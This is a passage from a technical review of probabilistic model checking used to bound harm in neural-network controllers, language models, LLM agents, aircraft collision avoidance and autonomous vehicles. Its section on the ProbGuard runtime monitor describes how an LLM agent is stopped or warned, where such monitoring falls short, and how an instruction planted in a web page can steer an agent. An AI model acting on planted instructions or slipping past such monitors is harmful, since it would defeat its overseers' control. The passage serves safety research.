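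However, a large box can give a safer network the same bound as a less safe one. Suppose that "degraded" covers wear readings from 0.5 to 1, and that the network works fast and repairs the equipment only when the reading is above 0.6. A single box for "degraded" has to allow both "repair" and "continue", so the bound for three steps is 0.00289, the same as for a network that never repairs anything. Splitting the box at 0.6 can lower the bound if readings below 0.6 are rare and the model includes their probability.

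Bacci and Parker reached a horizon of seven steps on both tasks. The pendulum's MDP grew to about 160,000 states, and to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the boxes with high bounds. The run took roughly 50 minutes. Cartpole needed about 75,000 states and 30 minutes. They used MOSAIC to prove that the pendulum could not fail within seven steps from part of its starting region. For large parts of cartpole's starting region, the bounds on the probability of failure were close to zero.

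In the standard cartpole simulation, each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a seven-step horizon covers only 0.14 seconds. A pole that will certainly fall half a second from now can therefore pass with a bound of zero.

### Progress since MOSAIC

Later work by Bacci and Parker covers networks that choose actions probabilistically, although Gross, Jansen and colleagues point out that its encoding limits the architectures it can handle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates methods that examine one decision from methods that follow a policy over many steps. A typical one-decision check tests whether any sensor reading within a margin of error could make a robot facing an obstacle choose "forward".

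Methods that check a single decision have become much faster. They do the same job as the first stage of MOSAIC, which maps the states where a network picks a given action. On a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. Of the newer methods, PREMAP mapped 90.8 per cent of those inputs in 12.8 seconds, and RF-ProVe mapped 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent. An analyst could compute a guaranteed harm bound from PREMAP's map by treating the unmapped inputs as possibly unsafe. With RF-ProVe's map, the bound would be only an estimate because of the small error.

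Tracking a policy's behavior over many steps remains difficult. Only three entries in the survey's comparison of methods do so, and Marzari and colleagues report that there are no standard benchmarks for it. Over-estimates grow with the horizon because each box must contain every state reachable from the previous box. The survey lists rare failures over long horizons as an open problem, which includes checking a threshold such as "at most one in a thousand over 10,000 steps". Many of these methods also assume that a network is piecewise linear, which is not true of transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

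### Language models, one token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far. Text generation is therefore a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far and each step adds one token. The complete chain is too large for any checker to build, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a prompt has about 3 × 10²² continuations of five tokens.

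In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely continuations. At each step, their program selects tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities total at least α or it has k tokens. It sends the remaining probability to an end state called "rest". A separate routine scores each text, for example by counting male and female terms, and the PCTL formula refers to that score.

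| Prompt | Property of the text | Model | α | k | Tokens | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | leans male | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| "The player won because" | leans male | Llama-2-7b | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | over 90% similar to the novel | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| "The exam was" | positive in tone | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 185 | 0.10 |
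| "Our story" | easy to read throughout | Gemma-2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 0.0158 |

These probabilities are exact for the reduced chain but only lower bounds for the language model, because text in the "rest" state never counts as having the property. If the cap of k tokens never applies, each step keeps at least α of the probability, so L steps keep at least α^L. The first row could therefore omit as much as 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, and the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71. With α = 0.6 and ten tokens, the omitted probability could exceed 0.99. If the cap applies, the loss can be larger.

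This error can make a model appear to meet a harm threshold that it actually exceeds. Mistral-7B would pass a bound of 0.05 on the reduced chain even if most of its harmful continuations were in "rest". Labelling "rest" as harm gives a valid upper limit on the probability of harm, but a bound of 0.001 over five tokens then requires α to be at least 0.9998, and the number of states rises steeply. In a comparison over only two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the chain for Gemma-2B from 499 states to 9,637, and the measured probability rose from 0.004 to 0.005.

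Model checking also loses its main advantage on language models. In the equipment example, millions of runs share three states, so the recursion handles them together. With a language model, two different texts never merge into one state, so the chain is a tree and the checker in effect adds up its branches. The experiment in the Mistral-7B row took more than 13 hours.

The result covers only five tokens, or about four words, for a single prompt. Gross and colleagues found that replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male-leaning text much more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock". The labels also describe text rather than events. Reproducing a novel's opening words comes closest to an actual injury, but even then the damage depends on how someone uses the text. The method is better suited to questions about short, fixed-format answers, such as whether a model will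 reply "approve" to a particular request, than to questions about harm over a deployment.

### Markov chains learned from an agent's runs

When a language model acts as an agent, a coarser state can be more informative than the exact text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes states that record the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, with labels such as "personal data exposed" or "budget exceeded". Researchers don't know the transition probabilities between these states in advance, so they estimate them by counting transitions in records of the agent's runs.

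Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) do this in *ProbGuard*, a monitor formerly named Pro2Guard. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, and each state is a list of answers to them. For a household agent, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. In the harm state, the stove is on and the agent has been away too long.

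Estimating probabilities from counts alone would give any transition missing from the records a probability of zero. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. Suppose a log of "fast, repair" shows the equipment in the degraded state 30 times, followed 27 times by normal, three times by degraded and never by harm. The absence of harm is unsurprising, since 30 repairs in a row avoid harm with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

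| Source of the degraded state's probabilities | Degraded to harm | Harm within 3 steps, from normal |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.01 | 0.000208 |
| Counts only | 0 | 0 |
| Counts with 1 added | 1/33 ≈ 0.03 | 0.00064 |

The added counts avoid a false zero, but when the records contain no harm, the harm probability depends mostly on the number added.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses PRISM's results to look up the probability of never reaching harm from the current state. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

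| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness and prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. But setting θ = 0.9 didn't keep unsafe runs below 10 per cent. As with the shields discussed earlier, a threshold applied at each step doesn't bound the probability that the whole run is unsafe.

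The household formula has no horizon, so it gives informative numbers only if the chain contains safe end states, such as a finished task. A label can still encode a time limit, as "away too long" does.

Wang and colleagues also applied the monitor to a driving simulator whose software isn't a language model. Some of the rules there set deadlines. For instance, a car close to a red light must stop within two control cycles of 0.1 seconds each, while other rules allow 100 or 200 cycles. A countdown added to the chain turns a missed deadline into a harm state. The deadlines set how quickly the car must respond and don't measure how long it will remain safe.

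The learned probabilities were too rough for a strict harm bound. In the driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, where it intervened only when the predicted chance of a violation was above 0.7. At θ = 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of safe scenarios. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but by their own calculation the household tasks need at least 530 to bring the sampling error within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. An error of 0.1 is still a hundred times a harm bound of 0.001. Estimates this rough can be used to identify which situations are more dangerous, which is enough for a warning system.

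More runs would not fix a badly chosen state. A language-model agent's next action can depend on anything in its context, including an instruction in a web page it read an hour ago. If none of the state's yes-or-no questions captures that instruction, the chain averages over agents that have read it and agents that haven't. The chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* end only in success or failure at a task, so they leave out damage done on the way to success.

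The monitor also changes the agent's behavior. ProbGuard learns its chain from runs recorded before deployment and doesn't update it, so the chain describes an agent that never receives warnings. To bound the monitored agent's probability of harm, the developer would have to record new runs with the monitor on and learn a second chain from them.

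## Studies of robots, aircraft and road vehicles

For robots and vehicles, a harm state usually corresponds to a position, such as that of a car that has hit an obstacle or an aeroplane that has left the taxiway. The transition probabilities are harder to obtain because they depend on what a camera detects, how quickly a pilot reacts and where other people move. The choice of these probabilities can change a result more than tenfold.

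Most formulas in these studies use F without a horizon. The runs still end, because the researchers built a clock, a counter or a natural stopping point into the model. If every run ends after 40 steps, F and F≤40 give the same probability.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Large airliners carry a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older system, TCAS, follows deterministic rules, and a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed that it can fail when pilots respond unexpectedly. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that engineers compute from an MDP. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) checked an early version of that table in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

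Their model covers the last 40 seconds before two aircraft reach the same point on the map, with one step per second. If the aircraft are then within 100 feet of each other in height, the model counts a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A state records the height difference and the two climb rates (21 values each), one of 13 combinations of advice and pilot response, and the time left. The model therefore has 21³ × 13 × 40 = 4,815,720 states.

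The probabilities are assumptions about how pilots and aircraft behave. A pilot who has received an ordinary instruction to climb or descend has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to follow it, so the average delay is five seconds. The other aircraft's climb rate drifts at random.

The main query is P=? [ F NMAC ], and the 40-second clock sets the horizon. The probability of a near collision from the worst starting state is 0.000692. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou noticed that late reactions caused most of these cases, so they also computed the probability of a near collision given that the pilot always reacts at once. The highest value was 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower.

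As written, the formula for the second figure is a conditional probability, which PCTL cannot express. It covers only the runs in which a slow pilot happened to react immediately every time, so it does not give the risk for pilots who always react immediately. These runs include every encounter that needs no instruction but only about one in six of those that need a single instruction, so harmless encounters count for too much. Suppose half of all encounters need one instruction, 1 per cent of those end in a near collision even with an immediate response, and the other half are harmless. Pilots who always react immediately would then have a risk of 0.005, but the conditional probability is only 0.0014. To find the risk for such pilots, the modeller has to change the probability of an immediate response from 1/6 to 1 and run the check again.

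A nested formula examined a defect that was visible in plots of the table. In some states ACAS X gives no advice although a near collision is imminent:

P=? [ F ( P≥1 [ X no advice ] ∧ P>0.1 [ F NMAC ] ) ]

The probability of entering such a state is at most 0.003 from any starting state, so the gap exists but few encounters reach it.

The grid affects the numbers too. Height and climb rate vary continuously, and the model rounds them to fixed values. For encounters drawn at random from a distribution that makes collisions likely, the same table gave these results:

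| Method | Probability of a near collision |
|---|---|
| 41 values for each quantity | 0.000485 |
| 101 values for each climb rate, 201 for height | 0.000290 |
| 38.8 million simulated encounters, no grid | 0.000248 to 0.000258 |

Here the coarse grid overstated the risk, which is the safe direction, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou warn that nothing guarantees this. They also found that a new table computed on a finer grid, with the penalties for each alert and near collision unchanged, made near collisions more likely. The finer table had a lower total penalty because it issued fewer alerts.

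PRISM loaded a simplified version of the model but could not analyse it, so the researchers wrote their own program. It runs the backward recursion one second at a time, which cuts memory use by a factor of 40.

The results apply once a dangerous encounter has begun. To get the risk per flight hour, an analyst would have to multiply by the number of such encounters per hour, which the model does not include. The other aircraft moves at random, and the researchers left a hostile or unlucky opponent to future work. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later criticised existing analyses for severely restricting the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and treated the encounter as a game instead. By then the aviation standards body RTCA had accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, in September 2018, according to *Adaptive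 Stress Testing* (2018).

### Confusion matrices in place of a camera

The ACAS X model does not include a camera, but many newer vehicles steer by images, and nobody can write down the probability of every image a camera might take. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing the camera and the neural network that processes its images with a table of the network's past mistakes.

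The system, an experimental one from Boeing, keeps an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's sideways position and heading from each image, and a simple controller then steers left, steers right or goes straight. The researchers divided position into five ranges and heading into three. They ran the network on 11,108 images whose true position and heading were known, and counted its answers. Such a table of true against predicted values is a confusion matrix. For the heading it reads:

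| True heading | Network answers "straight" | "left" | "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. When the plane points straight ahead, the network gets the heading right with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675 and reports a left turn with probability 0.304. The controller usually responds to that error by steering right. The method doesn't require access to the network's weights, and the table stays small even for a large network.

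There are two harm states, one for being more than 8 metres from the centre line and one for turning more than 35 degrees away from it. The formula for the first is

P=? [ F (cte=-1) ]

where cte stands for "cross-track error" and −1 marks a plane that has left the taxiway. Every run starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The horizon is a constant N in the model, which stops the plane when a step counter reaches N.

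Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted their main results without listing the values, but they published the code, and the probabilities for a short horizon are easy to calculate by hand. A plane can leave the taxiway in three moves if it wrongly steers right (probability 0.266), fails to correct the turn (0.199) and fails again (0.172). The probability of this sequence is 0.0091, and the matching sequence on the left adds less than 0.0001. The probability of turning too far within three moves is 0.017.

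The counter starts at 1, so three moves correspond to N = 4. Each move takes five transitions because the model handles perception, control and motion separately, so a bounded formula would need F<=15 to cover three moves. F<=3 would return 0.

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the network's errors are independent from one image to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and they name this as a limitation. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes one misreading is probably still there a moment later, so the second and third errors are more likely than the model predicts.

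The same assumption affects a safeguard they tested. A check on the network's internal activations rejects 17.9 per cent of the images, after which the system takes another picture. On the images that pass, heading accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent. The system stops the attempt after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections are independent, the probability of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million, but a dirty lens may cause all ten.

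### Lighting that lasts

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, dealt with one lasting cause of error by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. Each set has its own confusion matrix and therefore its own Markov chain, and each scenario lasts 20 steps. Two scenarios in a row give a horizon of 40 steps:

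| Lighting | Probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row pools all the images, as the 2023 study did. This overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. On the pooled figure, the system would fail a bound of 0.05, although it meets that bound if the airport uses it only in daylight.

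These figures hold for every starting distribution in which the plane is on the centre line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9. The remaining probability can be on any states. Since the error probability is a weighted average over starting states, it is highest when the most dangerous state has the full remaining 0.1.

This tenth accounts for most of the 0.030. When Watson and colleagues required the plane to start on the far right with probability at least 0.9, the worst-case risk in bright light was 0.215, so at least one state has a risk that high. Putting a tenth of the starts there contributes at least 0.0215. A plane that is certain to start on the line and pointing straight therefore has a risk of at most about 0.01 over the same 40 steps. Better positioning at the start would reduce the total more than a modest improvement in the network would.

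The analysis also works backwards from a given bound to find every starting distribution that meets it, so an operator knows when to switch the system on.

For longer trips, Watson and colleagues prove a version of the earlier window theorem that is much less strict about rare states. It requires a condition on the starting distribution that still holds for the surviving runs at the end of each period, rather than requiring every state to meet the bound. In bright light, they found such a condition with a risk of 0.01 per 20-step period, so the risk over k periods is at most 1 − 0.99^k, or 0.096 for 200 steps. If the lighting can change unpredictably between periods, the best condition they report for TaxiNet has a risk of 0.306 per period. The bound over five periods is then 0.84, which is too high to be useful.

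They applied the same method to a simulated model racing car that steers by laser measurements. Each segment of track is a scenario of 30 steps. Starting mostly from the middle of the track, the car had an error probability of 0.069 over four right turns, 0.338 over four left turns and 0 over four straights. A designer could use these results to allow clockwise circuits before anticlockwise ones. Errors include failing to finish a segment in 30 steps as well as hitting a wall, so 0.338 is not the probability of a crash. The controller always knows which type of segment it is on.

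Watson and colleagues advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models are highly simplified. In them, the network's error rate depends only on the position range and the lighting, so two planes at opposite ends of the same range get the same error rate in the same lighting.

### An emergency brake that may not see the obstacle

That assumption caused large errors in a study of a road vehicle. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic emergency brake in CARLA, a driving simulator. As the car approaches a stationary Toyota Prius, a neural network, YOLO11, checks each camera image for the Prius. The car brakes only when the network detects it, either lightly or fully depending on speed and distance.

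The safety property, G (d > 5), is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle. It has no horizon because the car always ends up either stopping or colliding, so the number of steps from a given start has an upper limit.

To measure how often the network detects the obstacle, the researchers drove towards it 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 observations. They grouped these by distance and estimated a detection probability for each group. They then let the brake operate in 500 separate runs that began 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true collision probability was between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95 per cent confidence.

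A model that used one estimated detection probability per group, much like a confusion matrix, missed the true value at every group width Cleaveland and colleagues tried, because the estimates contained sampling error and the detection probability changed with distance inside each group. They therefore gave each group a range of probabilities and used PRISM to find the highest and lowest chance of staying safe across those ranges. This interval contained the confidence interval from the 500 runs at every width, though wide groups produced wide intervals.

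The crash rate is a poor guide to ordinary driving. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and has 45 metres to stop, so it has to brake at about 4.4 metres per second squared from the first moment, and a few missed images make a collision likely. The detection data also come from a much slower approach, but the model treats an image from 30 metres away the same at either speed.

### A warehouse vehicle with a bounded formula

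*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula with an explicit step bound. The vehicle patrols a warehouse, and the model describes its surroundings by whether it is passing through a door and whether there is an obstacle in its path, a person nearby or another robot nearby. The model includes 12 of the 16 possible combinations as states, plus a single absorbing state called "fail".

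The transition probabilities come from test runs. In an empty area, for example, the next step brings another robot with probability 0.05, a person with probability 0.03 and a failure with probability 0.01. PRISM evaluated the same query from each situation in turn:

```
filter(state, P=? [ F<10 "fail" ], s=2)
```

The strict inequality makes this a horizon of nine steps. Some of the results were:

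| Starting situation | Failure within 9 steps |
|---|---|
| another robot nearby | 0.44 |
| a person nearby | 0.37 |
| a person and another robot nearby | 0.22 |
| nothing nearby | 0.20 |
| an obstacle, a person and another robot nearby | 0.11 |

With a bound of 0.25, the vehicle would pass if it started in an empty area and fail in six of the other situations. Checking all 12 starting situations is the most useful part of the study, because the operator can then see which ones to avoid or redesign.

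Surprisingly, however, the most crowded situation in the table is the safest, and meeting a person and a robot together is safer than meeting either one alone. The vehicle may slow down when its surroundings are busy, or the testers may have seen too few crowded situations to record many failures. Proma and colleagues don't explain the pattern or report the number of test runs, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

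The four missing situations all involve passing through a door with an obstacle in the way. For the case study, the researchers assumed that these situations never came up in testing and removed them, giving them a probability of zero. They acknowledge that this can leave out rare but dangerous situations. The model also represents every kind of failure as a single state.

The requirements refer to SIL 2, a level in the safety standard IEC 61508. That standard limits failures per hour for equipment in continuous use, but the study doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so its results can't be compared with that limit.

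### Letting the model checker choose the controller

All of these studies check an existing controller, but others search for one that meets the requirements. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues did this in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) for factory robots that work beside people. The controller decides when to trigger a safeguard such as an emergency stop. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues applied probabilistic model checking to the same task for a mobile robot in a prototype manufacturing cell.

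*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that combines this kind of search with a model of the network's mistakes. Păsăreanu and colleagues took the idea of replacing perception with a probability table from DeepDECS. Verification methods for neural networks can indicate when a prediction is trustworthy, and the synthesised controller can take that into account.

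A controller that suits one set of error rates may be unsafe under another. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) therefore presents a method that updates the network during operation, remeasures its uncertainty and uses PRISM to evaluate candidates for a new controller. A bound for the whole deployment would have to cover switches between controllers.

A model can also treat an unknown probability as a parameter. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that drives between waypoints in a radioactive area while a separate safety module limits its speed. The parameter is the chance that the robot strays into a forbidden zone at each step, so the developer can see how high that chance can get before the robot breaks a requirement.

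Explicit probability bounds appear in two recent robot studies, and both are loose. A robot that helps people dress, in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), has to satisfy

P<0.1 [ F s=8 ]

where state 8 means that the robot has aborted the task. The requirement comes from a hazard analysis. It has no horizon, and the tool that produces the study's formulas supports only reachability requirements. An aborted attempt is also not an injury, and may be the safest response to a problem, so the formula limits something quite different from physical harm.

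The other study, *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), has an agent visit a series of goals while avoiding a moving obstacle. On the way to goal k it must satisfy

P≥0.7 [ G (seg_k → ¬collision) ]

where seg_k is true between the previous goal and this one. This allows a collision probability of 0.3 per segment. If the agent used the whole allowance on each of five segments, independently, it would collide at least once with probability 0.83. The worst case covers every strategy the planner has been given, which is more than one fixed policy but fewer than all policies. An agent that departs from those strategies has no guarantee.

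### How the studies chose their horizons and bounds

The two best-justified horizons follow from how the systems work. ACAS X considers only collisions less than 40 seconds away, and emergency braking ends when the car stops. Păsăreanu and colleagues varied N instead of justifying a single value. Watson and colleagues based the racing car's 30 steps on a time limit for each segment, but did not explain that limit or the 20 steps used for taxiing. Proma and colleagues did not explain their nine-step horizon.

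None of the five main studies sets a bound on harm. Each reports a probability and leaves a regulator or operator to decide what level is acceptable. This is reasonable for research on methods, but it means none of these systems has passed or failed a harm threshold.

The researchers defined the harm states more carefully. Boeing, for instance, supplied the safety properties for the taxiing system, and the 8-metre limit follows from the taxiway's width. A developer who wanted a complete threshold could start from these definitions but would have to find T and p elsewhere, for example in accident statistics or a safety standard.

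| Study | Horizon | Unit of time | Bound on harm | Policy | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Essen and Giannakopoulou, aircraft encounters | 40 steps, from a clock in the model | 1 second | none | fixed table, random pilot response | all states 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, with no advice yet |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, taxiing | N, from a counter in the model | one control cycle, duration not given | none | fixed | centre line, pointing straight |
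| Watson and colleagues, taxiing | 20 steps per scenario | one control cycle, duration not given | none fixed; 0.01, 0.05 and 0.305 as examples | fixed | sets of distributions |
| Cleaveland and colleagues, emergency brake | none; the car stops or collides | fixed time step | none | fixed brake, free choice within ranges of detection probabilities | 50 metres away at 20 metres per second |
| Proma and colleagues, warehouse vehicle | 9 steps, in the formula | duration not given | none | fixed | each of 12 situations |
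| *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* | none; ends at the next goal | none | 0.3 per segment | every strategy given to the planner | initial state |

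## When the model's probabilities are wrong

A model checker computes the probability of harm in a model, which can differ from the real probability. In the equipment example's model, fast work degrades normal equipment with probability 0.01 at each step. If the true figure is 0.02, the probability of harm within three steps under "fast, continue" is 0.00576 instead of 0.00289. The checker would then correctly report that the model meets a bound of 0.003, although the real equipment exceeds it.

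### How model error grows with the horizon

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a million steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 0.37, so the probability of harm could be as high as 0.63.

The formula (1 − ε)^n holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred before. Suppose a model is certain to fail exactly once, at a random point in a million steps. Each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being the failure, so the formula gives about a 0.37 probability of a run without errors, but the true probability is 0. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the probability of a run without errors is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − nε, which is a weaker bound.

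A similar result covers a model whose probabilities are slightly wrong at every step. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the largest amount by which their probabilities for the same set of outcomes can differ. The normal state has probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 in one version and 0.98 and 0.02 in the other, so the distance between them is 0.01.

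Suppose every distribution in the model is within ε of the real one. Now imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same state. Two distributions at distance ε overlap in all but ε of their probability, so we can draw the two next states together in such a way that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. If they match, both systems are again in the same state, and the argument applies to the next step. They match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. When they do, either both come to harm or neither does. The two harm probabilities therefore differ by at most

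1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

A harm probability of at most p in the model thus becomes at most p + Tε in reality. The probability that the real system stays safe can be lower than (1 − p)(1 − ε)^T, because the errors may fall only on runs that are safe in the model. Over a single step, the real harm probability can therefore be as high as p + ε.

The proof requires the real distribution of the next state to be within ε of the model's, whatever has happened so far. The real system doesn't have to be a Markov chain. In the taxiing studies, a shadow that caused one misreading probably caused the next one too. If so, the real distribution after a first error was far from the model's, even if the average error rate was right. The result also extends to MDPs, because if no policy's harm probability changes by more than Tε, neither does the maximum.

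These limits are demanding. To keep the allowance for model error below 0.001 over 10,000 steps, ε has to be below one in ten million. But Tε is a worst case, and the actual damage depends on where in the model the error is. Each row below changes one probability in "fast, continue" by 0.01 and takes the difference from, or adds it to, the chance of staying put:

| True probability | Harm within 3 steps | Error in the model's answer |
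|---|---|---|
| as in the model | 0.00289 | 0 |
| degraded to harm is 0.11, not 0.1 | 0.00317 | 0.0003 |
| normal to degraded is 0.02, not 0.01 | 0.00576 | 0.0029 |
| normal to harm is 0.01, not 0 | 0.0323 | 0.029 |

Only the last error comes close to the limit of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Its effect is a hundred times that of the first, because it adds a direct route to harm from the state where the equipment spends most of its time. A modeller with limited time should therefore look for missing routes before refining the probabilities of known ones.

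Goodall and Belardinelli prove the Tε limit as a lemma for *RECREG*, whose shield can work from estimated transition probabilities. To keep the error over a look-ahead of H steps within ε′, they require each estimated distribution to be within ε′/H of the true one. The number of observations needed per state and action grows as the square of H/ε′, so a look-ahead ten times as long takes a hundred times as much data.

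Their proof then halves the error to ε′/2, which is too small. If the true chance of harm is ε′/H at every step and the model's estimate is 0, the error over H steps is almost ε′. The shield leaves a margin of ε′, so their conclusion still holds when the checker computes the probability exactly. It can fail by a small margin when the checker estimates the probability by simulation, because that adds further error.

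Searching for a good policy makes model error worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an operator tests ten repair methods 100 times each, and every method has a true harm probability of 0.01 per test. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one method will cause no harm in its tests. A model built from the raw counts gives any such method a harm probability of 0, so a search for the safest policy selects one. The model's error rate on ordinary data can therefore be much lower than its error rate for the policy the developer ends up using.

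### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A modeller who is unsure of a probability can enter a range, which turns a Markov chain into an interval Markov chain and an MDP into an interval MDP. The range simply replaces the number, according to PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, the manual page on writing such models. If the chance of degrading under "fast, continue" may be anything up to 0.02, the line for the normal state becomes:

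```
[] s=0 -> [0.98,0.9999] : (s'=0) + [0.0001,0.02] : (s'=1);
```

The lower limit here is 0.0001 rather than 0, as in PRISM's tutorial *Autonomous drone*, which models a drone in uncertain wind. This does not change the worst case. `Pmax=? [ F<=3 "harm" ]` returns 0.00576, which exceeds the bound of 0.003, and `Pmin=?` returns 0.000029.

The backward recursion still works, but in each round the program must find the worst distribution that the ranges allow. It gives every successor its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the successor from which harm is most likely. Suppose a repair leads to normal with probability 0.85 to 0.95, to degraded with 0.04 to 0.14 and to harm with 0.005 to 0.02. The lower limits add up to 0.895. Of the remaining 0.105, 0.015 goes to harm, which reaches its upper limit, and the other 0.09 goes to degraded. The worst distribution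 is therefore 0.85 for normal, 0.13 for degraded and 0.02 for harm.

In an interval MDP, both the policy and the probabilities are open. A query therefore has two parts, first "max" or "min" over policies and then "max" or "min" over probabilities, as PRISM's *Uncertain Models* page on properties explains. Suppose cautious work is a new mode whose chance of degrading the equipment lies between 0.0001 and 0.02, while every other probability is known. For harm within three steps:

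| Query | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmaxmax=?` | cautious, continue | 0.00576 |
| `Pmaxmin=?` | fast, continue | 0.00289 |
| `Pminmax=?` | fast, repair | 0.000208 |
| `Pminmin=?` | cautious, repair | 0.0000021 |

A harm bound over every policy has to use `Pmaxmax`. A developer choosing a policy to install can use `Pminmax` to find the one with the lowest worst-case harm. Here that policy is fast work, at least until the operator knows more about cautious work. The last query selects cautious work, but only under the most favourable value in the range.

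Ranges can also overstate the risk, because the program uses the worst value separately for each state and step. Suppose a valve sticks with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and harm occurs if it sticks at the first step and works at the second. If q is the same at both steps, the harm probability is q(1 − q), at most 0.25. With separate ranges, the program can set q to 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is a safe upper bound, and it is the right answer if conditions can change between steps, but using it may mean rejecting an acceptable system.

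The bigger weakness is that ranges cover only the transitions the modeller has listed. One remedy is to add a transition from every state to harm, with a probability of up to ε. This builds the worst-case allowance for unknown routes into the model, but the modeller still has to justify the value of ε.

### Bounds over many plausible models

A range treats all its values alike, even if the evidence makes some of them unlikely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the evidence to decide which models to take seriously. They start with a list of theories, each a complete candidate model, and give each a prior probability. As data arrive, they use Bayes' rule to update each prior to a posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that theory.

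Take three theories about the equipment under "fast, continue", with equal priors, that differ only in the chance of degrading:

| Chance of degrading | Posterior after 300 normal steps, 2 of them ending in a breakdown | Posterior after 1,500, with 15 breakdowns | Harm within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.0029 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0058 |

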